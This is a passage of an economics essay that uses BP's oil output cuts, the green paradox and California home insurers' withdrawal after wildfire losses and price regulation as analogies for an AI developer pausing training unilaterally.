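BP had decided both to produce less oil and to spend heavily on less profitable businesses, and investors could judge the two decisions separately. Elliott's demands suggest that it objected more to the spending than to the lower output. Shale investors had been happy with slower growth as long as they received the cash. An AI developer would find it hard to offer its investors the same bargain, because it would have to keep paying for most of its compute during a pause.

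The promise was also easy to break, because it set a size and a deadline for the cuts but no penalty for missing them, and it left most of the cuts to the end of the decade. BP kept its original target for two and a half years, about as long as Anthropic kept its 2023 promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. A six-week delay is much easier for a company to complete, since it can end before prices, managers or shareholders change.

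### Climate policy and oil investment

Other oil companies also had to decide how much to invest in a product that governments might restrict. In *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (2023), International Monetary Fund economists Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti used text analysis to measure how exposed each listed company was to climate policy, then compared exposure with investment across companies and over time. They estimate that climate policy reduced investment by about 6.5% between 2015 and 2019.

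That effect is modest compared with the fall of around 40% in worldwide investment in oil and gas production in the two years after the 2014 price collapse. The estimate also depends on text, and managers who cut spending for other reasons may find climate policy a convenient explanation. It covers only listed companies, while state-owned ones produce more than half of the world's oil and may have replaced some of the lost investment.

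The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn had predicted that policy could have the opposite effect, which he called the green paradox. If owners of oil or coal expect governments to limit sales in future, they may sell more now. At a discount rate of 5%, an owner who can make $40 on a barrel today or $80 in ten years would wait, because the later profit is worth $49 today. But if the owner sees more than about a 19% chance that a ban will make the barrel worthless by then, selling today is better, much as it would be if an oil lease were about to end.

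An expected limit on oil can give the owner of a working well a reason to pump faster and, at the same time, give a company a reason not to start a new project that takes decades to pay for itself. When BP increased its oil investment in 2023, it chose projects that would pay back quickly. A company that expects limits later might make that choice, but so might one that wants to profit from a temporary rise in prices.

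Studies of announced policies have found clearer evidence of the paradox in prices than in the amount of fuel burned. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) examined the years between the announcement and start of the US Acid Rain Program. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, but there was only some indication that power plants burned more coal and no evidence that they burned more high-sulphur coal. Lemoine (2017) found that coal futures rose when a climate bill collapsed in the US Senate in 2010. He estimates that the prospect of the bill had already increased emissions by more than 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 0.2% of annual US emissions.

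Norman and Schlenker (2024) found a larger effect for oil. They compared oil prices with a prediction market on an American climate bill of 2009–10, and found that oil became cheaper when the bill looked more likely to pass. They calculate that passing it would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2–4%. This estimate depends on how much more oil people buy when the price falls, so it is less certain than the fall in price.

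An AI developer that expects a law to limit training from a certain date has a similar reason to start its largest training run before then. A company that pauses voluntarily sets no deadline for its rivals, unless they take the pause as a sign that a law is coming. A law announced long in advance is therefore more likely to cause a rush than a company's own decision to pause.

### What rivals do when one company holds back

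When one producer withholds oil, the price rises a little, so other producers sell more and customers use less. The share of the missing oil that others replace is:

share replaced = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If a 1% change in price changes supply and demand by equal percentages (that is, if their elasticities are equal in size), rivals replace half of the oil a company withholds. Erickson and Lazarus (2014), studying the proposed Keystone XL pipeline from Canada, estimated that each extra barrel of production would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. If withholding oil has the reverse effect, rivals replace about 40% of it, and the world would have used about 600,000 fewer barrels a day had BP left a million a day in the ground. Large exporters with spare capacity could still choose to replace all of the withheld oil.

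Selling an oil field does much less to reduce total oil production than closing it, because the new owner can keep the wells running. BP planned to make its 40% cut through "active portfolio management", which includes selling fields. It sold its Alaskan business to Hilcorp, a private company, in 2020, and the sale counted towards the target because BP measured its cut from 2019. Shell sold its Permian Basin fields to ConocoPhillips in 2021 and later counted the sale towards its own goal of producing less oil.

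BP's figures for Russia show how far a company's reported output can differ from actual production. In 2022 BP stopped counting its share of the oil produced by Rosneft, a Russian company it partly owned. Its total reported output that year was about 40% lower than in 2019, even though Rosneft was still producing oil. BP had excluded Rosneft from the target it set in 2020, so this fall did not count as progress, but a reader who missed the exclusion could have thought BP had met its target early.

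Duchin, Gao and Xu studied the same problem in American industry in *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (2025), following polluting plants that companies sold after coming under environmental pressure. The buyers faced less of this pressure, and many already had supply contracts or joint ventures with the sellers. Pollution did not fall after the sales, but the sellers talked more about sustainability in calls with investors, received better environmental and social ratings, and had lower compliance costs.

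This is good evidence that pressure on one company can move a harmful activity without reducing it. But it comes from sales of working plants, which a buyer can run from the first day, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened if the sellers had closed them. An AI developer that pauses is more like a company that closes a plant or never builds it, because the developer keeps its model and a rival still has to train its own.

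The fear that a developer pausing alone only helps its rivals is most justified when those rivals acquire its resources, for example by hiring its researchers or renting its idle chips. Rivals also gain revenue from customers who leave, but a rival short of chips cannot quickly use that revenue to train faster.

The 40% figure for oil does not apply to AI, because the harm builds up differently. Each unburned barrel reduces emissions slightly, so a cut in production helps even if rivals replace part of it. A dangerous AI capability can do harm as soon as one company has it. If the leading developer stops alone, it delays that moment only by the length of its lead. If a company in second place stops, it may not delay that moment at all, unless its example persuades the leader to stop too.

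## Home insurers that stopped selling policies in California

A home insurer has to pay to rebuild the houses it covers when they burn, whereas much of the harm from burning oil is an externality. On 26 May 2023 State Farm, the largest home insurer in California, announced that it would stop accepting new applications the next day. No law required this, and State Farm had no agreement with its rivals to do it. More than three years later it had not resumed normal sales.

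### The reasons the companies gave

Allstate, another large insurer, had stopped selling new home policies in California in late 2022. It blamed wildfires, the cost of repairs and the price of reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy against their own large losses. It said a new customer would cost far more to insure than the customer would pay. State Farm (2023) similarly cited construction costs rising faster than inflation, "rapidly growing catastrophe exposure" and a difficult reinsurance market.

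In March 2024 State Farm went further and declined to renew about 30,000 policies on homes and other property. It stopped insuring apartment buildings too, which ended about 42,000 more policies. Together these made up just over 2% of its policies in the state. This time it also blamed "decades-old insurance regulations" (State Farm, 2024).

Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, the state's elected insurance commissioner must approve an insurer's prices, and consumer groups can challenge them. Insurers had to estimate future wildfire losses from at least 20 years of past losses instead of using a model of future fires. They also couldn't charge customers for reinsurance. Approval can take from six months to more than a year, according to State Farm (2026).

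The LA Times' *State Farm's California freeze* asked whether the company had stopped selling policies as a political ploy. State Farm had applied for a price increase three months earlier, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Settlement Stipulation*, and a regulator has more reason to approve an increase when it sees homeowners struggling to find cover. But the freeze continued long after the state had made large concessions, so bargaining is at most part of the explanation. Stopping sales would also have been an easy threat to carry out if State Farm expected to lose money on every new customer.

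### When each new policy loses money

An insurer sets its price before it knows what a policy will cost. To break even, it needs:

premium = expected claims + running costs + net cost of reinsurance

The net cost of reinsurance is what the insurer pays for it minus what it expects to get back in claims.

Suppose a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and has a 0.1% chance of burning in a wildfire each year, so expected wildfire claims are $400 a year. Building costs then rise by a quarter, the chance of a fire doubles and the net cost of reinsurance triples. The old rules let the insurer charge for the higher building costs but not for reinsurance, and the 20-year average still reflects the old chance of fire. The permitted premium includes $150 for profit.

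| $ per policy per year | Before | After, old rules | After, full cost allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 600 | 750 | 750 |
| Wildfire claims | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running costs | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Net cost of reinsurance | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Total cost | 1,600 | 2,550 | 2,550 |
| Permitted premium | 1,650 | 1,900 | 2,700 |
| Profit or loss | 50 | −650 | 150 |

Under the old rules, the insurer would expect to lose $65 million a year on 100,000 new policies. Selling more policies can't make up the loss, so its best option is to stop selling them.

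Higher building costs alone would not have caused this loss, because the permitted premium rises with them. But if the insurer had to charge the old $1,650 for a year while it waited for approval, it would still lose $200 on each policy.

State Farm General, State Farm's California subsidiary, reports that it paid out $1.26 for every dollar of premium over nine years, a cumulative loss of more than $5 billion. These figures exclude what it earned by investing premiums before paying claims. Nine years is also a short period for judging the cost of rare disasters, and this one included the very destructive fires of 2017 and 2018.

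### Capital and the price of reinsurance

An insurer also needs capital, the money it holds to pay claims in a bad year. Suppose it covers 10,000 homes, each with a $500,000 rebuilding cost and a 0.2% chance of burning down each year. It expects to lose 20 homes a year, or $10 million. If the homes are far apart and burn independently, it will almost never lose more than 35 in a year, or $17.5 million. If they are all in one town that burns down once in 500 years, the average loss is the same, but the insurer needs $5 billion in the year of the fire.

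Reinsurers can bear such a loss more cheaply because they also cover hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan, which are unlikely to happen in the same year. Their contracts usually last a year, so a change in their prices soon reaches insurers. As a rough guide:

reinsurance price = expected loss + capital set aside × return that investors require

Suppose a reinsurer promises to pay $1 billion if a disaster with a 2% chance occurs, and sets aside $200 million of capital for it. If investors require a 10% return, the price is $40 million, which covers the $20 million expected loss and a $20 million return on the capital. If a run of disasters makes investors nervous and they require 15%, the price rises to $50 million, even though the risk of this disaster hasn't changed.

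Keys and Mulder (2024), in *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, found evidence of this effect across the United States. Many mortgage lenders collect the insurance premium together with the loan payment, so the economists could work out what households paid. In the paper's first version, which used 47 million observations, average premiums rose 33% between 2020 and 2023, or 13% after inflation. By 2023, a household whose disaster risk was one standard deviation higher paid $500 more a year, up from $300 a few years earlier.

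The later version covers 74 million premiums from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of disaster risk insurers passed on to customers doubled. To find out why, Keys and Mulder compared places with different exposure to correlated wildfire and hurricane losses, which require the most capital. They concluded that the change sped up because world capital markets repriced catastrophe risk. Insurers in California therefore faced a rise in costs that the state's own rules did not cause.

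### Why one withdrawal encouraged others

Insurers also differ in how well they can tell a safe house from a dangerous one. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) combined wildfire risk estimates for individual properties with the prices in insurers' regulatory filings. Companies with coarser measures of risk charged relatively high prices in dangerous areas or did not sell there. The results fit a winner's curse, in which the company that wins a customer is often the one that underestimated the cost of insuring them.

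Suppose two houses look identical to a poorly informed insurer, but one will cost it an average of $1,000 a year and the other $3,000. The insurer offers to cover either for $2,000 a year. A better-informed rival then offers to cover the safer house for $1,200, leaving the first insurer with only the riskier house and an expected loss of $1,000 a year.

When one insurer withdraws, its rivals have a reason to follow. After State Farm stopped selling, homeowners applied to the remaining companies, and insurers that could not identify the worst risks had to charge everyone more or limit their sales. By State Farm's count, most of the 12 largest home insurers in California have paused or limited new policies since 2022. Rising costs affected all of them, so it is hard to say how many were reacting to one another. But an insurer's withdrawal makes the market less attractive to its rivals, whereas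 an AI developer's pause usually gives its rivals more to gain by continuing.

The California Senate Insurance Committee (2023) counted about 115 companies still selling home policies when State Farm stopped. Owners who could not get coverage from any of them could turn to the California FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort, which offers more limited coverage. About 590,000 property owners used it in June 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2021, according to The Korea Daily's *Farmers Lifts Home Insurance Policy Cap in California*.

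### The Los Angeles fires of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two large wildfires broke out in and around Los Angeles. They killed 31 people and destroyed or damaged more than 16,000 structures, according to a complaint that Los Angeles County later filed against State Farm. By the end of July, insurers had paid out more than $20.4 billion.

State Farm had turned away new customers for 19 months, but it still insured more homes in the affected areas than any other company. In February 2025, it estimated its direct losses at $7.6 billion, more than seven times State Farm General's capital of $1.04 billion. Turning away new customers had done little to reduce its exposure because it had kept renewing almost all its existing policies. Similarly, a developer that stops training new models leaves its existing ones in use.

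Reinsurance covered all but about $212 million of the $7.6 billion. Most of that reinsurance came from State Farm General's parent, State Farm Mutual, which kept much of the loss within the group. State Farm maintains that customers outside California do not pay for the state's risks. The parent does charge its subsidiary for reinsurance, but it very probably covered such a large loss partly with capital built up outside California.

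The subsidiary kept less than 3% of the direct loss, but the fires, together with its share of the FAIR Plan's losses, were still set to reduce its capital by about $400 million. The rating agency S&P lowered its financial strength rating. A much lower rating could have led mortgage lenders to reject its policies. In June 2025 the parent invested another $400 million.

In a March 2026 settlement, the state also let State Farm keep an emergency price increase averaging 17% but required it to avoid mass non-renewals that year, according to ProgramBusiness' *State Farm Agreement Allows 17% Home Insurance Rate Increase to Continue*.

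An insurer bears a loss only if it pays its customers what it owes them. ABC News' *New California insurance commissioner has a bold plan for state-run wildfire insurance* (2026) reports that a state investigation found State Farm had mishandled hundreds of claims, partly by underpaying them. State Farm says that most of the problems were administrative and that correcting them required only about $40,000 in extra payments, compared with more than $5.7 billion already paid. The investigation covered a sample of 220 files, so the $40,000 is weak evidence of the total underpaid. If underpayment was common, customers bore part of the loss.

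### New pricing rules and a partial return

In January 2025, California also began to apply new rules from its insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara. They let insurers use models of future catastrophes and include the cost of reinsurance in their prices, as Sumagaysay (2026), in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*, explains. In return, an insurer must do one of three things:

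- Reach 85% of its statewide market share in high-risk areas. A company with 10% of the California market would need 8.5% of the policies there.
- Increase its number of policies in those areas by 5%.
- Increase its number of policies by 5% by taking customers from the FAIR Plan.

The state approved the first price filings under these rules in December 2025. Mercury, one of the state's largest home insurers, committed to more than 6,000 new policies over two years and 38,000 in the long term, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Mercury Insurance and CSAA Expand Homeowners Coverage* (2025). In November 2025, Farmers, the second-largest home insurer, removed its limit of 9,500 new policies a month and credited the new rules, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

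Farmers asked for an average price increase of 6.99% and Mercury for 6.9%. Proposition 103 entitles consumer groups to a public hearing on increases above 7%, so both companies may have asked for less than they wanted to avoid a hearing.

State Farm waited longer and was still refusing new home customers at the end of August 2026. In September it filed plans to sell policies to owners who had made their homes more resistant to wildfire, according to Law360's *State Farm Plans Calif. Return For Fire-Hardened Homes*. In late November, ABC News still listed State Farm and Allstate among the insurers that had stopped selling new policies in California.

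The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog thinks homeowners have received too little in return for higher prices. It counted 12,189 promised new policies since January 2025, and only five of the ten companies that sought increases under the new rules had promised any. *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes* (Balber, 2026) divides the increases sought by the number of promised policies and gets $47,000 per policy. This ratio is misleading because existing customers pay most of the increases and receive coverage for their own homes. The count also leaves out policies sold without a formal promise, such as any Farmers gains by removing its limit. The state calls the figures "incomplete and premature", but as of late September it had not published its own.

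The FAIR Plan's growth is a better measure of how many owners still cannot find ordinary cover. The plan added about 16,000 residential policies in the first quarter of 2026, down from 35,000–50,000 a quarter between 2024 and September 2025, according to the California Department of Insurance's *California's second largest home insurer*. That was a rise of about 2.4%, which implies a total of roughly 680,000 policies by the end of March. The market was therefore still deteriorating, but more slowly, and the 12,189 promised policies would replace less than 2% of the plan's total.

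### How much was risk and how much was regulation

In the earlier example, the insurer loses $650 only because risk rises and the state limits what it can charge. It would make a small profit under the same rules if risk stayed at the old level, and it would keep selling at the new level if it could charge $2,700. Rising risk made insurance more expensive across the country, and California's price rules help explain why large companies there stopped selling instead of charging more.

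The timing of the insurers' return supports this view. Mercury and Farmers expanded less than a year after the costliest wildfires in California's history, when they had no reason to think the danger had passed but could charge more under the new rules. Reinsurance also became cheaper worldwide in 2025, so the rules probably do not fully explain the return.

A lack of capital explains State Farm's longer absence better than price limits do, since the company had received its 17% increase and could also use the new rules. Even before the fires, State Farm General had only about a quarter of the capital it held in 2016. The company attributes this decline to years of inadequate prices. If that is right, the old rules were still affecting its decisions after the state had replaced them.

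Allowing insurers to charge more will not make every home insurable in practice. If the house in the example had a 1% chance of burning each year, its wildfire claims alone would average $5,000 a year and its full premium would exceed $6,500. Some owners could not afford that, and an insurer might still refuse to cover a whole street of such houses because one fire could burn them all.

### Who carries the risk now

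State Farm stopped selling new policies with one day's notice because it expected to pay for the losses itself. Reinsurance did not remove this incentive, because insurers have to renew it every year and its price rises with the risk. Stopping also saved money immediately if new policies were unprofitable, whereas an AI developer that pauses usually gives up profitable sales. Other people would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model, and the developer would get no annual bill showing that the risk had grown.

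Insurers refused to cover some houses to limit their own losses, but those houses were still at risk of fire. Much of the risk moved to the FAIR Plan, which California's property insurers jointly support. When the Los Angeles fires left the plan short of money, the commissioner approved a $1 billion charge on insurers, divided by market share. State Farm General owed more than $165 million, and insurers could ask to recover up to half of their payments from customers.

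Suppose a $500,000 house insured by the FAIR Plan burns after the plan has spent its own funds. An insurer with a 16.5% share would pay $82,500, or $41,250 after recovering half from its customers. If it had insured the house itself, it would have owed $500,000 before reinsurance. By refusing to insure the house, it avoids more than 90% of the loss, and its competitors and their customers pay most of the difference.

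Homeowners bear another part of the risk. Keys and Mulder estimate that higher premiums reduced the growth in home values by more than $40,000 in the most exposed ZIP codes. Owners with FAIR Plan policies may also have to pay for damage that an ordinary policy would cover.

The total loss falls only if someone makes the houses less likely to burn. Suppose the owner in the example spends $6,000 on a fire-resistant roof and other protection, which halves the chance of fire from 0.2% to 0.1%. Expected claims fall by $500 a year. The owner recovers the cost in 12 years if the premium falls by the same amount, but saves nothing on insurance if the premium does not depend on fire risk. *Welfare Impacts of Climate Risk Classification* (Boomhower and Fowlie, 2025) shows that more precise pricing can strengthen this incentive, though it also exposes some households to higher premiums. Farmers Insurance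 (2026) included discounts for wildfire protection in the price plan it introduced in September.

Jane Kim, whom Californians elected as their next insurance commissioner in November 2026, wants to make the transfer of risk to the public explicit. Jergler (2026) reports in *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* that she plans to review Lara's rules and has proposed a compulsory public programme for wildfire cover. Private companies would still insure homes against other dangers. The programme would spend some of its money on fireproofing, and it would need support from state lawmakers and the governor.

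The premiums Californians pay for wildfire cover, about $3–6 billion a year, would go into the public fund. Insurers paid out three to seven times that amount for the Los Angeles fires in less than seven months. A similar disaster in the fund's early years would therefore exhaust it unless it had bought a lot of reinsurance or could borrow. The federal flood insurance programme charged many customers too little for decades and owed $25 billion by August 2017.
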